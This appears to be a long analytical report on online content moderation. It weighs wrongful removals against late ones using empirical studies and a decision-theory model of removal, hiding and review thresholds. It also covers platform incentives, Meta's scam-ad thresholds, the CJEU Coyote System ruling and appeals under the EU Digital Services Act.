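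McRae (2025) offers better evidence that stricter enforcement also removes lawful speech. In 2022 Google began requiring apps in its Play Store to remove violent threats and misinformation more strictly. McRae compared three similar "alt-tech" platforms that were exposed to this rule to different degrees, using more than 28 million posts from 62,000 users. Threats fell sharply on the exposed platforms and stayed low. Lawful but politically sensitive posts, including election denial, also fell. McRae finds that self-censorship does not explain the changes, so removal is the likely cause. The same pressure could affect any unpopular lawful opinion.

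### People who stop posting

A removal may also lead people to hold back lawful posts because they fear a penalty. Lawyers call this a chilling effect.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, followed 9.3 million Reddit users through 11.8 million removals between 2021 and 2025. Reddit's moderators often post a public explanation that names the user, so the researchers could compare each person's posting before and after. They gave each user a self-censorship score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that posting fell by about 84%. The average was 0.081 after removals for formatting mistakes and 0.145 after removals for harmful or illegal content. Users withdrew least after removals by bots, and the average score was 0.085 higher after removals by shared "modteam" accounts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a bot's decision feels less like a personal judgment, while a team account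 leaves the user with nobody to argue with.

These scores are low. The same formula would give an average of roughly 0.12 for ordinary month-to-month changes in posting, based on the published figures, so the study shows differences between kinds of removal more clearly than any general withdrawal. It also mixes correct removals with wrongful ones, so some of the withdrawal it measures may be no loss to free speech, as when a spammer stops posting.

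Other research suggests that removals do not have a large chilling effect on the people whose posts come down. A study of about 10,000 Reddit users, summarised by the University of Florida, found that people broke fewer rules after a removal and wrote posts that other users rated more highly, especially when they had received an explanation. Jiménez-Durán (2021) provides stronger evidence from a randomised experiment in *The Economics of Content Moderation*. He took 6,000 tweets, nearly all containing slurs about disability, and reported a random half of them to Twitter. The reported tweets were 1.4 percentage points more likely to disappear within three weeks, but the users who had posted them did not become significantly less active or less hateful. However, these people had broken the rules, and someone whom a platform falsely accuses of child abuse may react very differently.

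All three studies track people who had already posted. The people most likely to be deterred from posting may be bystanders, who are much harder to count. A platform records the time, rule and account for every removal, but it has no record of the nurse who sees a colleague's advice on safer drug use vanish and decides against writing her own. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts and 20 followers notice each removal. If one in 50 of those followers then drops a planned post, 400 lawful posts are never written, and if one in five does, 4,000 are never written, but the platform's records show 1,000 removals in both cases.

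To estimate how many posts removals deter, a researcher needs a comparison group that did not see the removals, which an experiment can create. In an experiment on a representative sample, Festic, Buchi and colleagues found that data surveillance made people less comfortable sharing opinions and looking for information online. This is evidence that deterrence of this general kind exists, but the experiment didn't measure the effect of removals, and people who feel less comfortable may still post.

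### Most of the audience comes early

The harm caused by a delay depends on how many people see the content before it is removed. One common measure is a post's half-life, the time it takes to get half of all its responses. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites half-lives of 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. A removal after one day therefore comes very late on Twitter but quite early on YouTube.

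*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much engagement Facebook prevented by removing posts. It used posts from 2,551 American news sources around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and predicted how many likes, comments and shares each removed post would have received if it had stayed up. In normal weeks, posts received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours, the median removal came 21 hours after posting, and removals prevented about 21% of the predicted engagement. Six days after the attack, Facebook began to remove older posts, and those removals prevented less than 1%.

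*Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise in English, Ukrainian and Russian and found that removals prevented 24% to 30% of the removed posts' predicted engagement. It tracked 2.6 million posts in the summer of 2023, and the typical post collected half its engagement in three hours, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). Most of the removed posts were spam of some kind, so neither study provides much evidence about threats or stolen images. Both studies also missed content that Facebook blocked before publication and many posts that it removed within hours. They mainly measure the effect of slow removals, so moderation as a whole prevents more engagement than their figures suggest.

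Schneider and Rizoiu modelled the spread of harmful posts like that of a disease. Each harmful post directly triggers *n* further harmful posts on average, and those trigger others. If *n* is below 1, the chain dies out after a total of 1 / (1 − *n*) posts, including the first. If the platform deletes every harmful post after a fixed delay, each post has time to trigger only *m* others, and the total falls to 1 / (1 − *m*). The share of harmful posts avoided is (*n* − *m*) / (1 − *m*).

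They estimated *n* from tweets about two subjects. For tweets with the hashtag #climatescam, *n* was 0.75, so one post led to a chain of four. Deletion after 24 hours would lower *n* to about 0.65 and shorten the chain to about 2.8, a reduction of 29%. For #americafirst, *n* was 0.44, and the same delay would shorten the chain from 1.79 to 1.55, a reduction of 13%. Late removal reduces the spread of the more viral subject by a larger share because each post it prevents would have led to more posts.

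The model optimistically assumes that the platform also finds and deletes each descendant within 24 hours. The researchers did not check which tweets were harmful, and they wrongly treat 24 hours as the legal limit under the DSA.

*Audit of takedown delays across social media* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective*) is the most direct study of illegal content. It simulated a network of about 10,000 accounts that post and reshare messages, and varied the average time before the platform deletes an illegal one. When the average delay was under nine hours, removal cut illegal content by 95% to 100%. When it was one day, removal cut views by about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal had no measurable effect on the amount of illegal content in circulation.

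| What the researchers examined | Time of removal | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts by US news sources, winter 2020–21 | Median of 21 hours | 21% of engagement |
| Facebook posts in three languages, 2023 | Not fixed | 24–30% of engagement |
| Model of two Twitter subjects, 2022 | Exactly 24 hours | 13% and 29% of harmful posts |
| Simulated network | One day on average | About 60% of views |

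The simulation gives a much higher figure than the others, partly because its delays vary. With an average delay of one day, the simulated platform removes half of the illegal messages within about 17 hours and an eighth within about three. Deleting a message also removes it from every feed at once, including feeds it reached through reshares, whereas real reposts and edited copies often survive.

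*If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even these estimates may be too high. It extends the same simulator and fits it to about 820,000 Italian posts and reshares on COVID-19 vaccines. It studies account bans and low-quality information, not takedowns of illegal posts. Deleting the worst accounts from a finished simulation reduced low-quality content a good deal, but banning them while the simulation was running reduced it less, because the remaining users reshared other low-quality posts instead.

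The Facebook estimates don't account for this kind of substitution, so they probably overstate how much removals improve what people see. Substitution matters much less to a person targeted by a particular post. If a woman's stolen photograph is removed, she gets what she wanted even if viewers see something else unpleasant instead.

### How long illegal content stays up

Truong and colleagues also estimated how long illegal content stays online, using 2024 data from the EU database of statements of reasons. The average time between posting and removal was about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. These are underestimates because the fitted curves give too little weight to the slowest cases. TikTok took about one day to remove content that endangered children and about six to remove intimate images shared without consent, while YouTube took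 about 36 days to remove defamatory content. Facebook consistently removes some posts about a month after publication, which Tessa and colleagues think could reflect batch reviews or scheduled software runs.

Most of this time passes before the platform knows about the content. Platforms report a median response of under 24 hours after a notice, so a strict deadline can shorten only the time between notice and response. The rest depends on how soon software or a person finds the post.

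Many illegal or forbidden posts stay online. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Violent ones were no more likely to have disappeared than the rest, and the hateful tweets with the most engagement were, if anything, the least likely. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets.

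An average Twitter user would have seen about one hateful tweet every two days and one violent tweet every three weeks. Tonneau and colleagues calculate that Twitter could have prevented 80% of the exposure to hateful tweets in English for about 1.3% of its annual revenue, by having people review the posts that software ranked highest. By that estimate, much of the harm from missed removals results from how much platforms choose to spend on review.

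### When every copy is a new harm

For a stolen or faked intimate image, the share of views prevented is a poor measure of harm. Suppose 10,000 strangers see a woman's photograph on the day an ex-partner posts it, and a year later her new employer finds it by searching her name. That one view in 10,001 may be the reason she loses the job. The simulated result that removal achieves nothing after 46 days concerns the total amount of illegal content in people's feeds, so it is not a reason to refuse this woman's request on day 47.

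Speed matters to her because each viewer may save the image and post it on another site, where she has to find it and report it again. If 2% of viewers save a copy, the chance that somebody has one is more than 50% after 35 views. Removing the image from the original site doesn't delete that copy. A new upload also starts with a fresh audience, so its half-life begins again.

The communities that trade such images adapt to removals. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) studies forums that share methods for making fake intimate images and cites earlier research which found that expelling these communities from one platform only moves the content to others. On one forum, a user discussed which kinds of fake image British law did not yet cover. Replacements are also easy to produce. At one point Grok, the chatbot on X, generated more than 6,700 images an hour, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*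 (2026). A victim who wins a removal may face a newly generated image the next day.

None of the delay studies interviewed victims or measured what happened to them, so they don't show how much an hour's delay hurts. The closest evidence is Jiménez-Durán's experiment, which covers a different group, the people attacked in hateful tweets. Most of the tweets in the sample were replies. When Jiménez-Durán reported one, the person it replied to spent about 10% more time on Twitter over the next three weeks, and about 13% more if annotators had judged the tweet to be an attack. This suggests that abuse silences its targets and that acting against it brings some of them back.

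The size of the effect is uncertain. Reporting made removal only 1.4 percentage points more likely, and Twitter confirmed violations in a further 6.6% of cases without any visible penalty. If the effect came only from those 8% of cases, the people attacked in them must have more than doubled their activity. Twitter may have penalised more authors than it disclosed, or the estimate may be too high by chance.

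### Comparing the two errors

| | Wrongful removal | Late or missed removal |
|---|---|---|
| What a correction achieves | Brings back the post or account, but rarely the lost audience or income | Stops further views, but does not undo earlier ones or reach saved copies |
| Who notices | The speaker, and seldom the readers | The person attacked, if they find the post |
| Who pays most | People who depend on one account, and groups whose speech software misreads | People whom the content shows, names or threatens |
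| What leaves no record | Lawful posts that people decide not to write | Targets who leave, and copies on other sites |

Platforms often treat removal as the reversible error because they can easily restore a post, but lawful posts also lose value over time. On Facebook, about 83% of engagement comes within the first 48 hours. If Facebook removed a lawful post at once and restored it two days later without promoting it again, the post would get about a sixth of its normal engagement. An essay that people find through search would lose much less. A video about a local election is worth little if it returns after the vote, which is why the timing of the strikes against the journalists in Waltham mattered so much.

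Each kind of error also harms some people more than others. Hate speech on Twitter did a little harm to each of millions of users and much more to the people it targeted. Wrongful removals do most readers no harm they would notice, but they repeatedly affect the same groups. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace*, name Palestinian content and LGBTQ+ content, which software misclassifies as explicit.

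Averages don't show the cost to a woman whose photograph is circulating or a teacher who has lost a million followers. In a survey of 3,000 American Twitter users, Jiménez-Durán told one group that Twitter acted on 9.1% of hateful tweets and told the other 3.6%. Both groups wanted about $34 to give up social media for a week, so typical users apparently place almost no value on a change in moderation.

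### Why neither error is always worse

Defenders of free speech have good reasons to fear wrongful removal more than delay. A platform that deletes lawful speech usually acts without a judge, the readers never find out, and nobody can count the people who stop speaking as a result. The French Constitutional Council similarly objected that platforms had to judge whether content was illegal before any court could when it struck down most of a 2020 law with a 24-hour removal deadline.

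The argument for leaving doubtful posts up is weakest when the content has no public value and the person it targets can't escape it. A private intimate image adds nothing to public debate, and removing it deprives no one of anything they had a right to see. Threats and abuse can also silence people, so leaving every doubtful post up does not necessarily produce more speech.

Advocates for victims make the opposite claim, that a platform can always restore a post but can never undo the harm of leaving it up. This is true of intimate images and credible threats. But a platform cannot restore deleted war footage that nobody else saved, or give a small business back the busiest season it lost to a wrongful removal. Removal also does not always prevent the harm. By the time a viral news post is 30 hours old, most of its audience has seen it, so a hasty removal prevents little harm and could still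 take down lawful reporting.

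## Choosing when to remove, wait or ask a human

Neither error is always worse, so a sensible removal rule has to depend on how much harm each would do for a given post, as well as how likely the post is to be illegal. Decision theory offers a simple way to combine the two.

### The removal threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a post is illegal, *w* the cost of a wrongful removal and *m* the cost of a missed one. A platform that removes the post makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so removal has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *w*. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of *p* × *m*. Removal is cheaper when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *w*, which rearranges to

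*p* > *w* / (*w* + *m*)

The right-hand side is the removal threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the platform does not need to express them in money. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) notes also maximizes the share of correct decisions. If a wrongful removal is three times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 75%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold is 10%, and the platform should remove many posts that are probably lawful.

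The invented service received 300,000 requests, of which 120,000 concerned unlawful content. Its software caught 85% of the unlawful items and wrongly flagged 10% of the lawful ones. Suppose the software also has a stricter setting that catches 60% of the unlawful items and wrongly flags 2% of the lawful ones.

| Setting | Wrongful removals | Missed removals | Total cost if *w* = 3, *m* = 1 | Total cost if *w* = 1, *m* = 9 |
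|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18,000 | 18,000 | 72,000 | 180,000 |
| Strict | 3,600 | 48,000 | 58,800 | 435,600 |

The strict setting avoids 14,400 wrongful removals but misses 30,000 more unlawful items, so it is the better choice only if a wrongful removal is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a miss. If only 10% of the requests concerned unlawful content, the strict setting would avoid 21,600 wrongful removals and add 7,500 misses, and it would be better if a wrongful removal were more than about 0.35 times as bad as a miss. A service may therefore need to change its setting when the mix of requests changes, even if its view of how bad each error is stays the same.

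*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes another approach, which is to remove as much as possible while keeping the software's precision at least as high as that of human moderators. The software can meet this target on average and still make bad decisions about some posts. Suppose it removes 900 posts that are each 99% likely to be illegal and 100 that are each 59% likely. Its overall precision is 95%, which may well match the human moderators'. But if a wrongful removal is three times as bad as leaving an illegal post up, the platform should have kept the last 100 posts.

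### What a review costs in time

A platform that is unsure can ask a person, but an illegal post keeps doing harm while it waits. Suppose that half of the harm a post has yet to do happens in every period of length *H*, its half-life. A review that takes time *T* then lets through this share of the remaining harm:

*f* = 1 − 2^(−*T*/*H*)

If harm has a half-life of 24 hours, 75% of the remaining harm occurs during a 48-hour review, which lasts two half-lives. If harm is proportional to audience size, the half-lives that Schneider and Rizoiu cite for each service imply that about 8% of the remaining harm on YouTube occurs during a 24-hour review, along with 56% on Instagram and nearly all of it on Facebook and Twitter.

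According to Truong and colleagues, laws in Germany and Austria before the DSA gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content and seven days for the rest. Giving difficult cases more time makes sense for accuracy. But if the harm has a half-life of 24 hours and the post stays visible during a seven-day review, 99% of the harm occurs before the reviewer decides.

Let *c* be the cost of one review, and assume for now that reviewers are always right. Reviewing a post while it stays visible has an expected cost of *c* + *p* × *m* × *f*, because an illegal post does harm during the wait. This is lower than the expected cost of leaving the post up permanently when *p* × *m* × (1 − *f*) > *c*, that is, when the expected harm that the review prevents exceeds the cost of the review. It is lower than the expected cost of removing the post immediately when *p* is below (*w* − *c*) / (*w*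 + *m* × *f*).

Suppose removing a lawful post and leaving an illegal one up each cost 100, and a review costs 2. If reviews were instant, review would be the best choice for any post with a 2% to 98% chance of being illegal. If a review takes 48 hours and half of an illegal post's remaining harm occurs every 24 hours, that range shrinks to 8% to 56%. Above 56%, immediate removal is better because of the harm the post would likely do during the wait.

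### Hiding a post during the review

As a fourth option, the platform can hide the post until a person has looked at it. Hiding prevents the harm if the post is illegal, but a lawful post loses part of its audience. If lawful posts lose their value at the same rate as illegal posts do their harm, hiding has an expected cost of *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *f*.

The corresponding cost for a visible post is *c* + *p* × *m* × *f*. Both *c* and *f* cancel, so hiding is better when *p* > *w* / (*w* + *m*), the same threshold as before. Once a platform can ask a person, this threshold determines whether the post stays visible during the review, and permanent removal without review requires a much higher probability. Hiding is better than immediate removal when (1 − *p*) × *w* × (1 − *f*) > *c*.

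The table shows the best action for three kinds of post, again assuming a review that costs 2, takes 48 hours and lets through 75% of the harm.

| Probability that the post is illegal | Equal errors (*w* = 100, *m* = 100) | Wrongful removal worse (*w* = 300, *m* = 100) | Miss worse (*w* = 100, *m* = 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up, no review | Below 8% | Below 8% | Below 0.9% |
| Review while visible | 8–50% | 8–75% | 0.9–10% |
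| Hide, then review | 50–92% | 75–97% | 10–92% |
| Remove at once | Above 92% | Above 97% | Above 92% |

The costs in the second column might apply to news during an election, and those in the third to a suspected intimate image. With the third column's costs, the platform should hide an image even if it is only 15% likely to be unlawful, but should not delete it until a person has checked it.

Some lawful posts lose their value more slowly. An essay that readers find through search might lose only 5% of its value in two days. If the two kinds of error are equally bad and an illegal post would do 75% of its harm in that time, hiding the post becomes the better choice once the probability that it is illegal exceeds about 6%. Some services reduce a post's reach during the wait, which makes sense only when it cuts the harm by a larger proportion than it cuts the post's value. If it cuts both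 in the same proportion, either full visibility or complete hiding will be at least as good.

Hiding can also be abused. If every notice hid its target for 48 hours, anyone could silence an opponent for two days by sending a false one. The man who said he was behind the copyright notices against The Dog Book asked for its pages to be offline for only 30 hours, which automatic hiding would have given him. A platform can reduce this risk by considering the sender's record when it estimates *p*. Article 17 of the DSA requires a statement of reasons for most restrictions on visibility, so a platform normally has to tell the author that it has hidden a post.

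### Queues and fallible reviewers

The length of a review depends partly on how many posts the platform sends for review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) presents an algorithm that accounts for this congestion when deciding which posts to send to reviewers. If reviewers handle 100 posts an hour and 4,800 are waiting, a new post waits 48 hours. Cutting the queue to 1,200 reduces the wait to 12 hours and the share of harm let through from 75% to 29%. Sending one more doubtful post to a busy queue therefore delays every post behind it, and the fixed price *c* doesn't include the harm from that delay.

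When reviewers are scarce, the platform should send them the posts for which a review saves the most. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that this minimises the total cost for any fixed number of reviews, and that each additional review saves no more than the one before. Suppose reviews are almost instant and cost 2. If wrongly removing a post and missing an illegal one each cost 100, reviewing a post that is 50% likely to be illegal saves 48, while reviewing one that is 95% likely saves only 3. But if a miss costs 900, reviewing a post that is only 5% likely to be illegal saves 43. A queue sorted by uncertainty alone would put that post near the bottom. Facebook has taken some of this into account. *QUEST* (2021) describes a simulation of its review queues in which software periodically picked out posts for human review according to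 their type, views so far and score.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and referring a case to someone no more accurate than the software only delays the decision. Yu and colleagues show that referring a set of cases to people raises overall accuracy only if the reviewers are right more often on those cases than the software would have been. Software is usually less accurate on the cases it refers than on the rest, so reviewers can often meet this condition even if they are less accurate on those cases than the software is overall.

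In the example with equal errors and a 48-hour wait, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time adds an expected cost of 2.5 to each review, because only 25 of the original 100 is still at stake when the reviewer decides. This narrows the range of probabilities at which review is worthwhile from 8–92% to 18–82%. The software should therefore decide more cases alone, although its accuracy has not changed.

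Human review may help little in a case like that of the dentist in Lyon, where asking the patient for evidence would be more useful than getting a second opinion from a reviewer who has no more information.

### Whether the scores can be trusted

The rule works only if the software's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the posts with a score of 80% really are illegal. Scores can lose their calibration even if the software doesn't change, for example when it is used on a service where fewer requests concern unlawful content. Suppose a post correctly scores 50% on a service where 40% of requests concern unlawful content. Before anyone reads a post on that service, the odds that it is illegal are 2:3. On a service where the share is only 10%, they are 1:9, six times lower. The same post's odds therefore fall from 1:1 to 1:6, and its probability of being illegal falls from 50% to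 about 14%. If the second service kept the old scores and hid everything above 50%, it would hide many posts that it should have left visible.

A platform can check its scores by labelling a random sample of posts at each score and comparing the labels with the scores. This is harder at the extremes, where the most serious content needs the most accurate scores. Yu and colleagues encountered the problem with software that predicted the days on which the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. They set the cost of a missed day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. They then compared a model that used six kinds of signal to predict when the software was wrong with a simple rule based on the software's own confidence. The model ranked cases by risk slightly better, but its cost was 0.567 a day, against 0.416 for the simple rule. The model had to recognise risks of around 1% from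 only 1,195 examples, and it sent 44% of days to reviewers, compared with 31% for the simple rule.

They also tried the system on ten other river stations. A check for unfamiliar data flagged every case, so the system sent them all to reviewers. This policy led to the smallest losses at eight of the stations, but only if there were enough reviewers and they made no mistakes. A platform that launches its software in a new language would face a similar choice, usually with too few reviewers. The river study did not measure the accuracy of moderation software, but its warning about small probabilities should apply to any system in which some errors do far more harm than others.

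### Whose costs, and whether to weigh them at all

Nobody has measured *w* and *m* for most kinds of content, so any number a platform uses is a judgement. The exact number matters less when the software is fairly sure. If people disagree about whether a wrongful removal is as bad as a miss or three times as bad, the threshold lies between 50% and 75%. A post at 90% is above it either way, so the disagreement affects only posts between those two figures. Accounting for the price of a review is also difficult, because the platform has to compare a reviewer's wages with the harm done by a threat or the loss of an account.

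The costs also vary between people. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs 1 for each of 99 people who rarely post and 1,000 for a makeup artist who gets her bookings through her account. The average is about 11. If a miss costs 1, a platform using this average will set a threshold of about 92%. That is far too high for the 99, whose threshold should be 50%, and too low for the artist, whose threshold should be 99.9%. The platform would leave up many posts by the 99 that it should remove, and still suspend the artist too readily. It could use separate costs for accounts with a business profile, but this would give famous or commercial users more protection than everyone else. Adding up costs also hides who bears them, since a total of 100 may be a small loss for each of 100 people or a serious loss for one.

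Some people reject this calculation because they think a company has no right to sacrifice one person's lawful speech to spare someone else harm, even if doing so reduces the total harm. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" that override calculations of general benefit. This objection is most persuasive against low thresholds. At a threshold of 10%, about nine of every ten posts that a platform removes near the threshold are lawful, and each person who wrote one could object that the platform removed it while believing it was probably lawful.

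The difficulty with this argument is that people targeted by threats or stolen images have rights too, and leaving the post up may violate them. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows the law to limit many rights if the limit is proportionate and respects the essence of the right, so European courts weigh rights against each other within limits. Every removal practice also implies some ratio between the harm of wrongly removing a post and the harm of wrongly leaving it up, even if no one has written it down. An outsider can calculate this ratio, but that does not make it fair.

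A reasonable compromise is to fix certain protections first and use the formula only within them. A platform might decide that it will never permanently delete a post at a low probability, and that it will always tell the author and allow an appeal. A 10% threshold is much easier to defend if posts that reach it are hidden for two days while a human decides than if they are deleted. A platform also may not use its own cost estimates to avoid a legal duty. If a notice makes it plain that a post is illegal, the platform is expected to remove it under EU law, however highly it values the post.

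### Why a platform's costs differ from society's

So far, *w* and *m* have included the costs to everyone. A company has an incentive to count only its own costs, which depend heavily on the law.

When a platform wrongly removes an ordinary post, it loses a little advertising income and may have to answer a complaint. The author can sue, but one lost post is rarely worth a lawsuit. Missing an illegal post can be much more expensive, at least after someone has reported it. Under the EU's notice-and-takedown rule of 2000, a host that ignores a valid notice loses its exemption from liability. American law protects platforms more, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has shielded services from nearly all liability for users' content since 1996 (Tuchtfeld, 2023).

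In an invented example, a wrongful removal costs a company €1, and ignoring a notice about an illegal post carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a €20,000 claim, an expected cost of €20. The company then lowers its expected cost by removing any reported post whose probability of being illegal is above 1 / (1 + 20), or about 5%, even if a threshold of 50% would be better for society as a whole. Before anyone has reported the post, leaving it up might cost the company only €0.10 in reputation if it is illegal, so the threshold is 91%. The company therefore has little reason to look for illegal posts, but a strong reason to remove posts as soon as someone complains, including many lawful ones.

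Paid advertising changes the calculation because each removal costs the platform revenue. Reuters reported in November 2025 that internal documents showed Meta banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud (reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). In the formula, a 95% threshold means that wrongly banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster continue. Some caution is reasonable because a ban can ruin an honest business, but fraud victims can lose their savings. One man lost C$40,000 to a cryptocurrency scam run from a friend's hacked Facebook account.

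Meta charged advertisers more to win ad auctions if it suspected them of running scams but they fell below the threshold. Meta says these "penalty bids" were meant to make scammers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. Penalty bids are a fifth option alongside removing, hiding, reviewing and leaving up, but the platform earns more from each suspected scam it still shows.

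The documents also compare the penalties Meta expected, up to $1 billion, with the $3.5 billion that the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk brought in every six months. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue. Meta disputes this account, saying that the documents give a selective view, that the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit, and that it cut user reports of scam advertisements by 58% in 18 months.

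### The Coyote System ruling

In June 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made the hosting exemption harder to claim. The case concerned Coyote System, whose French driving app relays drivers' warnings about police checks. French law lets the authorities temporarily ban such apps from relaying warnings about certain checks in a limited area. Coyote System argued that such a ban would force it to monitor everything its users sent.

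A provider qualifies for the exemption only if it neither knows about nor controls the information it stores. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Information society services* (2026), a provider has control if its algorithm determines "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" it passes the information on. The Court made an exception for algorithms that merely categorise and index information to make it easier to find. García Vidal (2026), in *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State*, stresses that knowledge and control are independent tests. A provider with control therefore loses the exemption even if nobody there has seen the content because the process is automated.

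Almost every large platform ranks posts, so lawyers immediately disagreed about how far the ruling goes. Church (2026), in *The end of the hosting defence as we know it*, thinks it may remove the exemption from any service that uses an automatic recommendation or moderation system. The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, reads it more narrowly. The Court cited with approval an earlier case about YouTube, in which it had accepted that a platform could recommend videos based on users' preferences and still be neutral. On this reading, a platform loses the exemption only if its algorithm goes further and sets the order or conditions of distribution in the platform's own interest. However, a feed designed to keep people watching advertisements seems to do that.

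Schmon (2026), in *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability*, published by the EFF, argues that the Court defined control too broadly. Every host has some control over what it displays, so control should mean making the content one's own. Coyote System combined drivers' reports into a new layer of information, which is quite different from ranking posts. Schmon adds that EU legislators, while negotiating the DSA, rejected proposals to remove the exemption from platforms that organise or promote content. The Court was interpreting the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, so this is a good reason to expect a different result under the DSA. The DSA keeps nearly the same exemption, but its Article 7 adds that voluntary, good-faith searches for illegal content do not by themselves make a platform lose its protection. That should answer at least Church's concern about moderation systems. It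 does not resolve the question of ranking, though, and recital 18 of the DSA still mentions "knowledge of, or control over" information.

One court has already applied the broad reading to the DSA. Fraudsters had used the name of Finanzfluss, a German financial education company, and the face of its co-founder Thomas Kehl in fake profiles and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026), the company reported more than 250 of them in one month and had to assign a full-time employee to the work. Meta removed what the company reported, sometimes only after weeks, and new fakes appeared almost daily.

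On 16 September 2026 the Frankfurt Regional Court held that Meta's advertising auction and feed ranking gave it control, so the exemption did not apply. It ordered Meta to stop distributing such content, pay damages and disclose how many views and how much revenue the fakes generated. Each further violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000, and the order extends to variations such as "finanzfluss499" (Rijo, 2026, *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*). The judgment is not final.

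Johnson (2026), in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, calls the standard unworkable because it treats ranking as proof that a platform knows what it ranks. Johnson misstates the legal test, which does not require knowledge once a platform has control. The practical objection remains, since a platform could be liable for content it had no realistic way of finding. Johnson also argues that punishing platforms does not deter fraudsters, but punishing them can make fraud less profitable if they respond by showing fewer fake advertisements, and only the platform can change a 95% threshold.

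A platform that loses the exemption is liable only if the person suing shows that national law holds it responsible. In a defamation case, this may depend on whether the platform counts as a publisher. According to Matheson, the platform also loses the protection of the EU's ban on general monitoring duties, so a member state could require it to search everything its users post.

In the invented example, the company's threshold was 91% for unreported posts and 5% after a notice. If platforms became as liable for unreported posts as for reported ones, the 5% threshold would apply to every post from upload, and the software would remove a great deal of lawful speech. The threshold would probably fall less than this in practice, because many claims would fail under national law. For scam advertisements, a lower threshold could be an improvement, because the platform's revenue from them pushes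 its threshold up. The Court could confine this effect to advertisements by limiting the ruling to content that platforms are paid to distribute, but the test it announced in June applies to ranking of any kind.

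## Appeals inside the platform and to independent bodies

Any removal threshold leaves some decisions wrong, so it matters how easily the people affected can get them reversed. In the EU, the DSA gives them a right to an explanation and then lets them complain to the platform, ask an outside dispute body to review the decision, or sue. Both sides of a removal request have these rights, so the patient who accused the dentist in Lyon can contest a decision to delete the review, and the dentist can contest a decision to keep it.

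Suppose the site deletes the review and the patient objects. The route looks like this:

| Step | What it covers | Time | Who pays | Binding on the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | The platform's explanation | Due by the day the restriction starts | Platform | Not applicable |
| Internal complaint | Law and house rules | Six months to file; a "timely" answer | Platform | Yes, as its own decision |
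| Dispute body | Law, house rules or both, depending on the body | 90 days, or 180 for very complex cases | Mostly the platform | No |
| Court | Law, including the contract between user and platform | No fixed limit | The parties, and often the loser in the end | Yes |

The DSA exempts micro and small companies from the rules on complaints and dispute bodies. A small review site would still owe the patient an explanation, but the patient's next step would be a lawsuit.

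### Statements of reasons

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) lists what Article 17 requires the platform to state: the restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration; the facts it relied on; any use of software; how to contest the decision; the law or house rule it applied; and why the content falls under it. The patient needs that last reason most. If the platform writes only that the review "violates our guidelines", the patient can't tell whether to send a photograph of the needles or argue that the rule doesn't cover reviews.

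The Act requires a statement to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) that this phrase has no benchmark, so each platform chooses its own level of detail.

Many platforms explain very little. Brandes took one statement from each of 25 platforms in the EU database, and in 18 of them the free text never explained why the item broke the rule. Under a stricter reading, the number was 24. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked the results. The messages users receive may also be fuller than the database entries. For example, they must explain how to appeal, and the database has no field for that.

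The Austrian regulator's dispute service, RTR, sees the messages that users receive. According to RTR's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), some users complained that they had received no reason, and others only a general reference to the platform's community standards. In some cases the platform told RTR that it had been right to suspend the account but had given the wrong reason, citing spam or impersonation when it meant hate speech. A user who is given the wrong reason will prepare a defence that doesn't address the actual accusation. RTR adds that it can't always tell whether the platform failed to explain itself or the user left something out. Germany's regulator received 2,033 complaints about possible DSA breaches in 2025, and heise online's *DSA Report* lists inadequate reasons for account suspensions among the main grievances.

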